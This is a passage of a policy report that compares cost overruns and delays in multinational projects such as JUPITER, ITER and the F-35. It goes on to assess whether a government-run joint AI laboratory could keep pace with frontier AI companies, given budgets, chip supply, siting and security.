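If Germany had bought JUPITER alone, it could have skipped the hosting agreement and the contest between host countries, which together took about 12 months. It would still have needed a public tender and a data centre. Sharing the machine therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the total time, unless it also slowed the later stages, which cannot be determined from the dates.

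### Comparison with xAI's first Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI built the first stage of its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. In early September Musk announced that this stage was online and had taken 122 days "from start to finish", which puts the start in early May. The closest equivalent period for JUPITER runs from the data centre contract to the inauguration.

| | JUPITER | Colossus, first stage |
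|---|---|---|
| Work on the site begins | January 2024 | May 2024 |
| Owner declares the machine in service | September 2025 | September 2024 |
| Time taken | 19 months | 4 months |
| AI chips | about 23,500 | 100,000 |
| Chips installed per month | about 1,200 | 25,000 |
| Power | 17 MW | about 150 MW |

Both machines use Nvidia chips of the same generation, so the chip counts are reasonably comparable. By this measure, xAI installed chips about 20 times as fast. The gap is still large if the site search is included. If xAI had spent three months looking for a site before starting work, it would have taken seven months in total, compared with 45 for JUPITER.

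xAI had some advantages that had nothing to do with how it made decisions. It moved into an empty factory, while Jülich needed a new data centre. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them before it had air pollution permits, which a public research centre could hardly do. Musk's end date may also be generous, because outsiders doubted that the site had enough power in September to run all 100,000 chips at once. But JUPITER was not in full production at its inauguration either.

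EuroHPC's voting rules cannot explain much of the difference in building time. By January 2024 the Commission and Germany had chosen the site, the supplier and the budget, so little was left to vote on. The work still took almost five times as long as xAI's. To match xAI's speed, a joint project would need an existing building, a ready supply of power and suppliers willing to put its order first, as well as quick decisions.

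### The part that Europe tried to invent

With JUPITER, governments also tried to develop new hardware and buy a working machine at the same time. EuroHPC wanted a second, smaller part of the system to use Rhea1, a processor from the European company SiPearl, partly to show that Europe could make its own processors. In mid-2024, the plan was still for more than 1,300 Rhea1 nodes.

By September 2026 SiPearl was only just delivering the chips to the manufacturer. Rißka reported in *Deutscher Supercomputer* that Jülich would install just 162 nodes with them and 582 with processors from the American company AMD. Rißka expects that when the European chips are fully in use in 2027, they will at best match processors from two generations earlier.

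The A400M had a similar problem when governments insisted on a new European engine. JUPITER was affected much less, because its two parts can work separately and Jülich could buy a substitute for the missing processors. ITER's managers have no substitute to buy when a vacuum vessel sector is late.

### A slower second machine

EuroHPC announced the purchase of its second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, about 29 months after approving a host, which is slower than might have been expected. It approved the host, a French-led consortium, on 15 June 2023, exactly a year after choosing Jülich to host the first machine (EuroHPC JU, 2023). The partners announced the hosting agreement in June 2024 (EuroHPC JU, 2024) and the purchase in November 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

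| Stage | JUPITER (months) | Alice Recoque (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of host to hosting agreement | 6 | 12 |
| Hosting agreement to contract | 10 | 17 |
| Contract to inauguration or planned acceptance | 23 | 20 to 25 |
| Total | 39 | 49 to 54 |

The paperwork for the second machine, Alice Recoque, took almost twice as long, although the same organisation was buying it under the same regulation. The buyers may have been waiting for better hardware, since it will use a newer generation of AMD chips. The host team was also new to the process, which is the purpose of the five-year rule.

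### Unspent money and empty posts

EuroHPC has had more trouble spending money than getting it. According to the European Court of Auditors, EuroHPC held €905 million in cash at the end of 2024, up from €841 million a year earlier. In 2021 the European Commission approved 39 extra posts so that EuroHPC could manage about €7 billion of funding. EuroHPC should have filled them all by the end of 2023, but 14 were still vacant a year later. The auditors warned that the vacancies could prevent EuroHPC from carrying out its plans.

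Spending slowed further in 2024 because the EU gave EuroHPC the new task of setting up "AI factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with help for start-ups and other users. To pay for the first ones, EuroHPC cancelled or postponed other investments. It committed only 22 per cent of that year's investment budget from the EU's Digital Europe programme, compared with 89 per cent in 2023.

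By the end of 2024, EuroHPC's private members had supplied €2.8 million, or 0.3 per cent, of the €900 million expected from them under the regulation for 2021 to 2027. Across the EU's research joint undertakings, members other than the EU had on average reached 26 per cent of their target, according to Science|Business.

This does not show that companies are unwilling to invest, because the rules exclude private members from buying supercomputers and setting up AI factories, which make up about 70 per cent of EuroHPC's activities. Private members can contribute only by working on certain innovation projects, which are a small part of the remaining activities. The auditors had reported the problem in earlier years, and they expect EuroHPC to miss the target unless the EU changes the target or the rules.

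Buying from vendors has its own risks. EuroHPC paid advances to a supplier whose finances later came into question, and it estimated that it could lose up to €88.4 million. The auditors do not name the supplier.

### The AI factories by late 2026

EuroHPC chose hosts for its AI factories more quickly than it had chosen Jülich. It invited proposals in September 2024 and selected seven hosts that December, with about €765 million of EU money for their projects. By September 2025 it was overseeing 13 AI factories, including one based on JUPITER. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* describes how that factory was expanding its infrastructure and services through Nvidia's programme for start-ups. New machines have taken longer. JUPITER, which EuroHPC ordered before the AI factories existed, is still Europe's most powerful supercomputer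 and among the five fastest in the world, according to Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers*. Assembly of Alice Recoque was due to start before the end of the year, with acceptance in the second half of 2027. The most advanced AI factories are to have up to 25,000 AI chips each, about as many as JUPITER and far fewer than the leading AI companies use.

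## Does multinational control cause the overruns?

Sharing control among governments probably caused some of the delay in these projects and a smaller part of the cost growth. It is hard to be much more precise because the projects differ in so many other ways.

| Project | Members | How they decide | Cash share | Who gets the work | Cost growth | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
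| ITER | 7 | unanimity on the total budget | 10–20% | each member's industry | 142% (Europe's bill, real) | 12 years to deuterium-tritium operation | under construction |
| Space Station | 5 | NASA, if consensus fails | almost none | each partner's industry | over 72% (US part, 1993–2001, nominal) | nearly 4 years by 2001 | occupied since 2000 |
| Large Hadron Collider | 25 today | mostly majority votes | most | low bidders, with a correction | 44% (nominal, wider scope) | 4 years | found the Higgs boson |
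| European XFEL | 12 | council, Germany paying 58% | about half | members' institutes and suppliers | about 29% (real) | 2 years | in use since 2017 |
| FAIR | 9 | council, Germany paying about 70% | mixed | members' institutes and suppliers | about 150% (price years unclear) | about 10 years | under construction |
| European Spallation Source | 13 | unanimity on raising the cost cap | about 70% | members' institutes and suppliers | up to 30% | 4 to 5 years | under construction |
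| Ariane 6 | some of ESA's 23 | participating states vote | nearly all | geographic return | no comparable figure | several years | flying since 2024 |
| Eurofighter | 4 | all four governments | all | in proportion to orders | 75% per aircraft (Britain) | 4½ years | in service |
| A400M | 7 | all seven, through one agency | all | one main contractor | 10% for governments, plus the company's losses | 4 years | in service |
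| F-35 | 9 | the United States | all | competition, with some work set aside | about 100% per aircraft (nominal) | 5 to 7 years | in service |
| Franco-German fighter | 3 | all governments and both companies | all | equal shares | – | – | abandoned in 2026 |
| JUPITER | 2 paying | the European Commission and Germany | all | open tender | unknown | at least 8 months | in use since 2025 |

The cost figures use different baselines and prices, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. No single column explains the results. The F-35 had one clear leader and was funded in cash, yet its cost per aircraft doubled. The European XFEL received half its budget as parts rather than cash and did fairly well. ITER requires unanimous decisions, receives very little cash and has one of the worst records, but FAIR did about as badly with a host that pays most of the bill. Twelve projects are too few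 to separate the effects of so many differences.

### How often large projects overrun

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, and his colleagues have collected data on project costs for more than two decades. One of their samples covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021). *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives inflation-adjusted averages from a larger database. The group normally measures overruns against the budget at the formal decision to build.

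| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | On or under budget | More than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% | 48% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 60% | 9% | 42% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% | 25% |
| Defence | 132 | 49% | 49% | 18% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

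Few of the projects in the database are likely to be multinational, since most are roads, mines, railways and IT systems. Yet overruns as large as those of the joint projects are common in the riskier categories. Nuclear power stations are probably the closest match for ITER, and their average overrun of 120 per cent is not far below the 142 per cent growth in Europe's ITER bill. The Space Station's cost growth is close to the aerospace average. The Eurofighter and F-35 look worse than the defence average, partly because their figures are costs per aircraft, which rose when governments cut their orders.

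Overruns vary widely around these averages. Some 41 per cent of IT projects exceed their budgets, and they must do so by at least 178 per cent on average to produce the overall average overrun of 73 per cent. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) describes such extremes with a power law, in which the chance of an overrun larger than *x* is roughly proportional to 1/*x*^α. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and in practice the measured average tends to keep rising as researchers add projects. Of 23 project types, only IT had an α that low. Where a few extreme overruns dominate the average, one very expensive joint project is weak evidence about joint projects in general.

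Critics have attacked both the data and the explanation. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui object that Flyvbjerg's original sample of 258 projects is not representative of transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, because they include every project with reliable data rather than a random sample. They think this makes overruns look smaller than they are, since well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to withhold theirs. That is plausible for roads but less so for famous failures, which leave plenty of public evidence. Outsiders also have trouble checking the data, because many sources supply their figures only under confidentiality agreements.

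Flyvbjerg blames overruns mainly on optimism and deliberate underestimation. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say there is no evidence that these are the main cause, Forster (2018) reports in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*. Data on how often projects overrun are useful whichever side is right. A more serious limitation is that the published averages do not separate multinational projects from national ones, so they cannot isolate the effect of shared control.

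ITER's supporters might also object that nothing in the database resembles a fusion reactor. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Uniqueness Bias* that planners too readily see their own projects as one of a kind, and that this leads to poor performance. But comparing ITER with projects that were nearly as novel is still fairer than comparing it with roads.

### Three American projects of similar novelty

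The United States controlled three scientific projects that were also technically new. The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator in Texas with two 54-mile rings. The National Ignition Facility in California aims 192 laser beams at a capsule of fusion fuel. The James Webb Space Telescope is mainly American, though Europe provided some of the equipment and the launch.

| Project | Early estimate | Last or final cost | Growth (nominal) | Delay | Outcome |
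|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider | $5.3 billion (1987) | over $11 billion (1993) | over 108% | about 6 years | cancelled in 1993 |
| National Ignition Facility | $2.07 billion (1995) | $3.5 billion (2009) | 69% | about 7 years | completed in 2009 |
| Webb telescope | about $5.0 billion (2009) | $9.7 billion (2021) | 95% | 7½ years | launched in December 2021 |

The Super Collider's estimated cost had reached $8.25 billion by 1991. *Federal Research*, GAO's testimony to Congress (Rezendes 1993), said this left out about $1.2 billion, including the cost of the detectors. The US government also planned to spread the work over three more years, which would add at least another $1.6 billion. No foreign government had forced this delay. According to the project's own laboratory, if federal funding stayed at $550 million a year, overheads and inflation would consume so much of it that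 the collider could never be finished.

The National Ignition Facility had problems similar to ITER's, but they arose within one government department. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) found that the budget and contingency were too small from the start, and that the project manager had no control over separately funded laser research that the machine depended on. The official above the manager assured Congress that all was well despite growing evidence of trouble. Later, the Department of Energy could not get its three weapons laboratories to agree how, when or at what cost to finish the facility. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) gives a final construction cost of $3.5 billion, although managers had by then moved some essential tasks, such as building concrete doors to protect staff from radiation, into a separate programme.

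The size of the Webb telescope's overrun also depends heavily on the baseline. Its cost rose by 95 per cent from the 2009 baseline, but GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) put the 2011 estimate of $8.8 billion at almost nine times the 1999 projection. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) attributes the overruns to early technical and management problems, the contractors' performance and low reserves. Faults in Europe's Ariane 5 rocket threatened a further delay in 2021, but by then the telescope was seven years late.

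All three are well known partly because they went badly, so they probably exaggerate the usual overrun on national projects. But they do show that the cost of a new machine can double even when a single government is in charge. More recent American projects have also gone over budget. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) reports that nine of the US nuclear weapons agency's 16 current major projects have exceeded their budgets by at least 20 per cent, or are expected to. Two buildings at one site account for 80 per cent of the total overrun.

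### Other reasons why joint projects look expensive

Governments seldom share easy projects, so a joint project can have a larger overrun than a country's average project even if sharing control adds nothing to it. Suppose a country, Aster, builds nine ordinary telescopes that each cost 20 per cent more than planned, and one giant telescope that costs 60 per cent more. Its average overrun is 24 per cent. Aster, Birch and Cedar then build another giant telescope together, and it also costs 60 per cent more than planned. The joint overrun is two and a half times Aster's average, but the same as the overrun on the giant telescope Aster built alone.

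Novelty probably has the largest effect on overruns. ITER's engineers were still designing parts years after the members had divided the work, and the Webb telescope needed a sunshield unlike any built before. JUPITER mostly used hardware that a vendor already sold, and it was less than a year late.

Optimistic estimates are another shared cause. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider with no contingency, and the managers of the National Ignition Facility set aside too little. A joint project may face more pressure to start with a low estimate, because its supporters have to persuade several finance ministries. But the Super Collider's supporters had to convince only Congress, and they still left the detectors out of their estimate.

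Cancellation also distorts the comparison. The Super Collider's recorded cost growth is only about 108 per cent because Congress ended the project with over 80 per cent of the work still to do. The cost could have risen much further had it continued. ITER survived, so its later increases appear in the record. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) predicted that Congress would become more likely to keep funding the Super Collider as it spent more, even without foreign money, but Congress cancelled the project eighteen months later.

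### What shared control added

Evidence from inside each project is more useful than comparing totals, because it can show what a single owner would have done differently.

A single owner could have ordered ITER's whole vacuum vessel from one manufacturer and paid for design changes without waiting years for a shared reserve fund. It would also have had fewer organisations to coordinate when the vessel's first sectors did not match their specified dimensions. But it would still have faced the French nuclear regulator, an unfinished design and probably the cracked cooling pipes. Shared control therefore seems to have done more harm at ITER than in most of the other cases, but nobody can say how much of the €9.4 billion rise in Europe's bill it caused.

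The Eurofighter's four assembly lines are a clearer example of waste. The A400M's seven governments accepted one line in Seville, so a joint programme does not have to duplicate its factories. Germany also ordered extra aircraft to protect its workshare, which a country building alone would have had no reason to do.

Rough estimates from two cases suggest that partnership can be a substantial cause of overruns without being the main one. The savings that Russia failed to bring and the costs it added explain about a quarter of the Space Station's cost growth between 1993 and 2001. Sharing JUPITER accounts for about a quarter of the time it took. The two figures match by coincidence, since one measures money and the other time.

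Waiting for consent can do more damage than these figures reflect. A disagreement between partners ended the Franco-German fighter project, which two rival companies had a claim to lead. By contrast, CERN's members had one organisation ready to build the Large Hadron Collider, and they took only six months to resolve the dispute that held up its approval in 1994.

Nationality may therefore matter less than whether the person responsible for the result also controls the money and the work. ITER's Director-General lacked that control, as did the manager of the National Ignition Facility. RAND's comparison of American aircraft found similar trouble among armed services under one government. Sharing a project among countries makes divided authority more likely and harder to correct, because no superior can overrule the partners.

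### The Manhattan Project

The United States, Britain and Canada built the first atomic bomb together, and they did it extremely fast. In December 1942, Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research office, wrote to President Roosevelt that he could expect enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, at a cost of $400 million (National Security Archive, 1942). The first test was on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after that period ended, although the project did not yet have material for six bombs. The cost was about $2 billion, five times Bush's estimate, according to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011).

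Roosevelt and Churchill agreed the terms of the partnership in August 1943 in the *Quebec Agreement* (reproduced by Atomic Archive). On paper it was a real partnership. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would approve the programme and allocate scarce materials, and neither the United States nor Britain could use the bomb against another country without the other's consent.

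The United States nevertheless controlled construction. The agreement promised a full exchange of research between people working on the same problems, but it left information about large plants to "ad hoc arrangements". This wording let General Leslie Groves, the project's head, withhold technical details from the British, according to a comment by his biographer Robert Norris on *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012). The British had almost no access to Hanford, where the Americans made plutonium, and Groves kept most American information from the Canadians.

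The partners still made a difference. Nineteen British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, according to the historical page *British Mission*. One of them, James Tuck, suggested the explosive lenses that helped compress the plutonium. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theorists, called the collaboration "absolutely essential" to his division's wartime work. Groves praised the British but always added that the United States would have succeeded without them.

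Several unusual conditions made this speed possible. The United States paid most of the cost and could probably have continued if its partners had left. James Conant, another senior American science official, judged in 1942 that losing Canadian heavy water would be tolerable, but that losing Canadian uranium would be riskier. Britain had no large-scale programme of its own to protect. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, says Britain reluctantly accepted American leadership because it could not afford a full effort during the war. The partners mostly supplied scientists and raw materials, so the project did not have to fit together bomb parts made in different countries.

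Money was also unusually easy to obtain. Bush asked Roosevelt to request funds that the President could spend at his own discretion, so that nobody would have to defend the project before a congressional committee. The project had high priority for scarce wartime resources. Managers pursued three methods of making bomb material at once because they did not know which would work. This cost far more than choosing one but reduced the risk of delay.

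The Manhattan Project shows that foreign participation need not slow a project down. It is much weaker evidence about shared control, because the Americans kept control of most engineering decisions. The partnership also made secrets harder to keep. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb.

### Protection from cancellation

Foreign partners may help a project survive when support at home weakens. The Super Collider's managers wanted $1.7 billion from abroad but had received only about $15 million by December 1992. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) lists the lack of foreign money among critics' most frequent arguments. Rising costs, poor bookkeeping and pressure to cut the federal deficit also counted against the project. Senators cared less about foreign contributions than House members did.

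In the same year, the House spared the Space Station by a single vote, and it supported the project much more strongly once Russia had joined. This seems to be strong evidence that foreign partners protect a project from cancellation, although the American Institute of Physics put more weight on jobs. The Station supported far more jobs than the collider did, in more parts of the country.

ITER is a somewhat better test, because the United States took part both with and without a binding promise to build. It left in 1998, before promising to build anything, but has stayed since signing the 2006 treaty. Contracts for American companies may also explain why it stayed. The protection against withdrawal depends on a binding commitment. France and Germany had worked on their fighter for eight years, but they could still abandon it because they had not committed to production.

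A commitment that keeps a project funded through a bad budget year can also keep it going when it should be cancelled. Congress spent more than $2 billion on the Super Collider and got no working accelerator, but cancelling it avoided at least $9 billion of further spending at the 1993 estimate. ITER's members would find it much harder to cancel their project.

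## Could a joint AI laboratory keep pace with frontier AI companies?

ITER is twelve years behind its 2010 schedule for burning deuterium and tritium, but its magnets are still as useful as they would have been on time. An AI laboratory that fell even two years behind would be running models that companies had long since surpassed. For the laboratory to keep pace, its members would probably have to pay in cash, let the budget multiply within a few years, and leave most decisions to one government or a strong director. Of the earlier projects, only the Manhattan Project came close to meeting all three conditions.

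### How fast the companies are moving

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 around June 2026 and had released its successor, Fable 5.2, by mid-November, about five months later. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then led the research group Epoch AI's capability index, according to its *Our latest work*.

Some developers follow closely behind the frontier companies and let anyone download their models. In cybersecurity, the best of these open-weight models was six to seven months behind the best closed models in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A joint laboratory would have to stay within seven months of the best closed models, because otherwise its members could do as well, at least in cybersecurity, by downloading an open-weight model.

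Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023. Growth may still be slowing, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

The largest single sites have grown faster. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest, built for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts by November 2026. JUPITER, by comparison, is limited to 17 megawatts. Microsoft plans to have 2,263 megawatts at a site in Wisconsin by 2028. These data-centre figures are estimates,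 and Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing bill has been quadrupling each year. It now spends more in a month than CERN's 25 members pay in a year. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

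Companies may not be able to sustain their current rate of investment. In June, five large cloud companies were on course to be investing more by the third quarter than their operations brought in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If lenders and shareholders stop covering the difference, a joint laboratory will find it easier to keep pace.

### What a 23-month wait would cost

ITER's Council received the 2024 baseline at a meeting that ended on 20 June 2024 (ITER, 2024). Fusion for Energy's accounts, signed 23 months later on 29 May 2026, still did not show that the members had agreed to pay for the whole plan.

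If the chip capacity sold per quarter doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of 2^(23/9), or about 5.9, over 23 months. This factor applies to sales of new chips, not to all the chips in use.

Suppose a joint laboratory plans to buy 5 per cent of the world's new AI computing power each quarter, but its members keep orders at their initial size until they approve a new plan. As the market grows, the same order will amount to less than 1 per cent of it after 23 months, even if the laboratory keeps all its commitments and receives every delivery.

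Other decisions described earlier would have cost a laboratory more or less than this, at today's growth rates:

| Decision | Months | Growth in chip capacity sold per quarter | Growth in the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN's members resolving their dispute over the Large Hadron Collider | 6 | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
| EuroHPC choosing JUPITER's host and agreeing terms | 12 | 2.5 times | 3.3 times |
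| ITER's members considering the 2024 baseline, up to May 2026 | 23 | 5.9 times | 9.8 times |
| Seven governments rescuing the A400M | 27 | 8.0 times | 14.5 times |
| EuroHPC buying Alice Recoque after choosing its host | 29 | 9.3 times | 17.7 times |

ITER's builders kept working while they waited, using the new baseline as a working plan. At its November 2024 meeting, the Council approved a 2025 budget that conformed to the baseline, and the members asked for more effort to reduce risks and costs (ITER, 2024).

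An AI laboratory could also work under a provisional plan, paying its staff and training models on the computers it already had. But it would need permission to place orders several times larger than its last ones, whereas ITER needed a fairly steady income during those months. Governments that have not agreed on a total are unlikely to give that permission provisionally.

### Where government procedure would slow the work

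The budget would probably be the hardest problem. A laboratory that started with €2 billion a year for computing would need €8 billion in the second year and €32 billion in the third to match Anthropic's rate of growth. By comparison, ESA's members set a record in 2025 by committing 31 per cent more than they had three years earlier, and CERN's members cut their contributions while it was building the Large Hadron Collider.

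*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the United States and its allies increase funding in stages, starting with a pilot project and then deciding every one to two years whether to build a larger computing cluster. This limits what they can lose, but the laboratory would need new approval for each stage. If each decision took the six months that CERN's members needed in 1994, the laboratory would spend between a quarter and half of its time waiting for approval, unless the members started deciding before each stage ended.

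Chips would be hard to get quickly because other customers will already have ordered the current generation. Belfield therefore proposes an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy the next generation before it exists. This suits governments, which buy slowly. JUPITER's tender and contract took ten months, but a laboratory could go through a similar process while waiting for the chips to go on sale. The American government can also use the Defense Production Act to require companies to fill its orders first, a power other members would not have over an American chipmaker. Members would have to resist asking for home-grown processors, which arrived years late at JUPITER.

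Members would next have to agree on a site. ITER's members were deadlocked for about 18 months between France and Japan. Belfield would put the cluster in the United States, which has the power supply, the companies and the security services. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests a neutral country such as Singapore. Members could avoid choosing by dividing the computers among several countries, much as the Eurofighter programme divided assembly among four lines, but Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way.

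Pay would matter more than it does at CERN. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which an organisation owned by governments cannot offer. Hausenloy and colleagues expect their laboratory to attract people through its reputation, funding and exclusive access to resources. CERN recruits that way because it has the only Large Hadron Collider. A laboratory that was behind the companies would have much less to offer researchers. Nationality rules would further limit whom it could hire. EuroHPC had trouble filling even administrative posts.

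Strict security could slow hiring and research. RAND has defined five levels of protection for AI models, and defending against determined governments requires one of the top two. When Belfield wrote, no company met even the third. At many government facilities, staff must be citizens, accept vetting of their finances and private lives, and get permission to attend conferences abroad. They may work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield thinks such rules would severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research.

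A multinational laboratory would also have to decide whose vetting to trust. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept the British out of their plutonium plant, but a member of the British team still passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Countries that already share intelligence would find it easier to agree on vetting than a group that included China. Governments may impose the same rules on companies, which would remove much of the laboratory's disadvantage.

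Finally, somebody has to decide when to train a model and who may use it. In Belfield's description, the laboratory could either run a model centrally and let users in member countries send requests, or give copies to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield also discusses a separate treaty on chips, under which chips would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. If a joint laboratory used such chips for its own work, any member could veto a large run, whereas ITER's members need unanimity only for their largest decisions. It would be faster to agree on safety tests in advance and let the director release any model that passed them.

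### How an AI laboratory would differ from a reactor

An AI laboratory can buy most of its equipment, so it would not have to wait for two countries to make steel pieces that fit together. That removes one of the ways shared control added to ITER's delays. The laboratory can also turn money into useful capacity much sooner than a reactor project can, provided a building and a power supply are ready.

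AI models are also easier to copy than fusion reactors, and a stolen or published model works as well as the original. A late starter can therefore build on an open-weight model or license one from a company instead of repeating every earlier step. Easy copying also gives governments a reason not to join, since they may get much of the benefit without paying. Strict secrecy would probably not prevent copying for long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Toby Ord's argument that key ideas would escape even under security like that at Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind.

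Plans for AI computing become obsolete much faster. In 2024 Belfield tentatively expected the first training run on a one-gigawatt cluster in about 2028. The New Carlisle data centre had passed one gigawatt by November 2026, although its owners may not use all of it for a single run. A treaty that fixed a laboratory's size using 2024 forecasts would already look too modest.

AI also does part of the research that produces the next AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. But when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, none met its standard for an employee. Still, if better models speed up research, a company may extend its lead by using its best model internally before anyone else has it.

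A joint laboratory could pay to use frontier companies' models in its research, but security rules might make this difficult. Hausenloy and colleagues want their proposed laboratory isolated from the internet, and secure government buildings often ban ordinary office software. The companies would have to install their most valuable models on the laboratory's own computers. Without those models, the laboratory's researchers might work more slowly than their competitors, no matter how many chips they had.

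### The case that it would be too slow

Hatz's review of 43 works found that critics of AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones point to AI's fast and unpredictable development and to the large role of private companies. Applied to a joint laboratory, the argument is that it would need approval from several finance ministries to build a data centre, while a company's chief executive could order one without them.

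Supporters of joint projects concede much of this. Belfield expects an allied project to be more bureaucratic than the market, and thinks consensus or formal voting would risk gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a central laboratory could be inefficient and that several competing groups would probably make faster progress. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that governments tend to write international safety standards slowly while AI changes quickly.

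EuroHPC's history supports the critics. Its JUPITER supercomputer took 45 months to go from the call for hosts to inauguration. At the present rate, quarterly chip sales would double five times in that period. ITER's budget rules would be even worse for a laboratory that had to grow.

But sharing the machine accounted for only about a quarter of that time, which means much of the criticism also applies to national laboratories. ITER also supports the critics less than its reputation suggests, because a laboratory that bought standard chips would avoid many of ITER's engineering problems. Their case is strongest on money, because governments have rarely agreed to raise spending as fast as AI companies now do.

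### One leader, with companies as contractors

Belfield proposes a partnership in which the US government makes the final decisions, allied governments share the cost, and existing AI companies do much of the work for profit. The model is the F-35 program rather than CERN, because frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. Allies could argue or leave, but they would have no formal right to decide anything.

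Belfield uses seven criteria to compare this partnership with a purely private project and a purely American one. Belfield ranks the partnership first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. The criteria do not include speed, but Belfield argues that the allies' combined chip industry and talent would give the partnership a clear lead over any rival.

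Ho and colleagues describe a looser arrangement called a Frontier AI Collaborative. It could pay companies for access to their models, or fund them to develop new ones, and then make the technology available to countries that companies serve poorly. Such a body could stay near the frontier by buying from the leading companies, but it would have little influence over how they developed their models.

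A later step in Belfield's plan could make keeping pace much easier, partly by holding the laboratory's competitors back. Once the partnership was working well, chipmakers would sell it their best chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else until the next generation arrived. Private developers would join the partnership, build smaller models or adapt its models. The American government would have to be willing to ration chips to some of the country's most valuable companies.

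The F-35 programme shows that a single leader can decide quickly, but it still ran years late and far over budget. Belfield acknowledges the overruns but gives $400 billion as the cost of initial research and development, whereas GAO's similar figure also included buying the aircraft. Belfield's comparison therefore makes a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars look more like an ordinary research programme than it is.

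An AI laboratory under pressure to keep up with companies would also be tempted to proceed before it finished testing, as the United States did with the F-35. Lockheed Martin could modify a faulty jet, but a laboratory that had sent copies of a dangerous model to licensed organisations in a dozen countries might not be able to recall them all.

Contractors would also have considerable power, as governments found when they had to rescue the A400M. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they would work for the laboratory while competing with it. They might reasonably keep their best people and ideas for their own products. Belfield hopes a share of the profits would make them willing partners.

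Allies would have some influence even without votes. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make essential parts of the chip supply chain, as Russia and Europe supplied essential parts of the Space Station and Orion. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to build a laboratory without the United States, but admits that this would be a second-best option and that East Asian countries depend on American protection. The European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion over five to seven years, or €14 billion to €20 billion a year, on AI research inspired by CERN. Anthropic alone now spends at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on computing.

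Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, offers a compromise that Belfield mentions briefly. An American company, Comsat, managed it in its early years, and members' votes depended on how much they had invested. An AI laboratory organised this way would give its largest funder the most influence without letting it ignore the other members. EuroHPC's tenders use a similar method, which is quick when one country provides most of the national funding. Several large funders could still delay a decision if they disagreed.

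With enough money, a lead partner and experienced contractors could probably bring a joint laboratory close to the frontier. But most members would then be paying for a project they did not control, as Europe and Japan did on the Space Station.

### Doing without parity

Ho and colleagues also propose an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. It would need powerful computers and access to companies' models, but it would not have to build the best model.

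How far a joint laboratory could fall behind frontier companies and still be useful depends on its research. Designing safety tests may require only the ability to send requests to a company's newest model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the model itself, but Ho and colleagues think an older, less sensitive one may be enough. Findings from old models may not hold for new ones, so a gap of several years would still reduce the value of the work.

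This project would need companies' cooperation but would not have to match their pace. Companies might refuse access to their models for fear that visitors would copy one or learn how to build it. The institutes that supply CERN's detectors have no such conflict, because they all want the same data. A separate project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places. Even so, this use of a joint laboratory best fits what governments have managed before, because slow budgets would limit its work without making it worthless.

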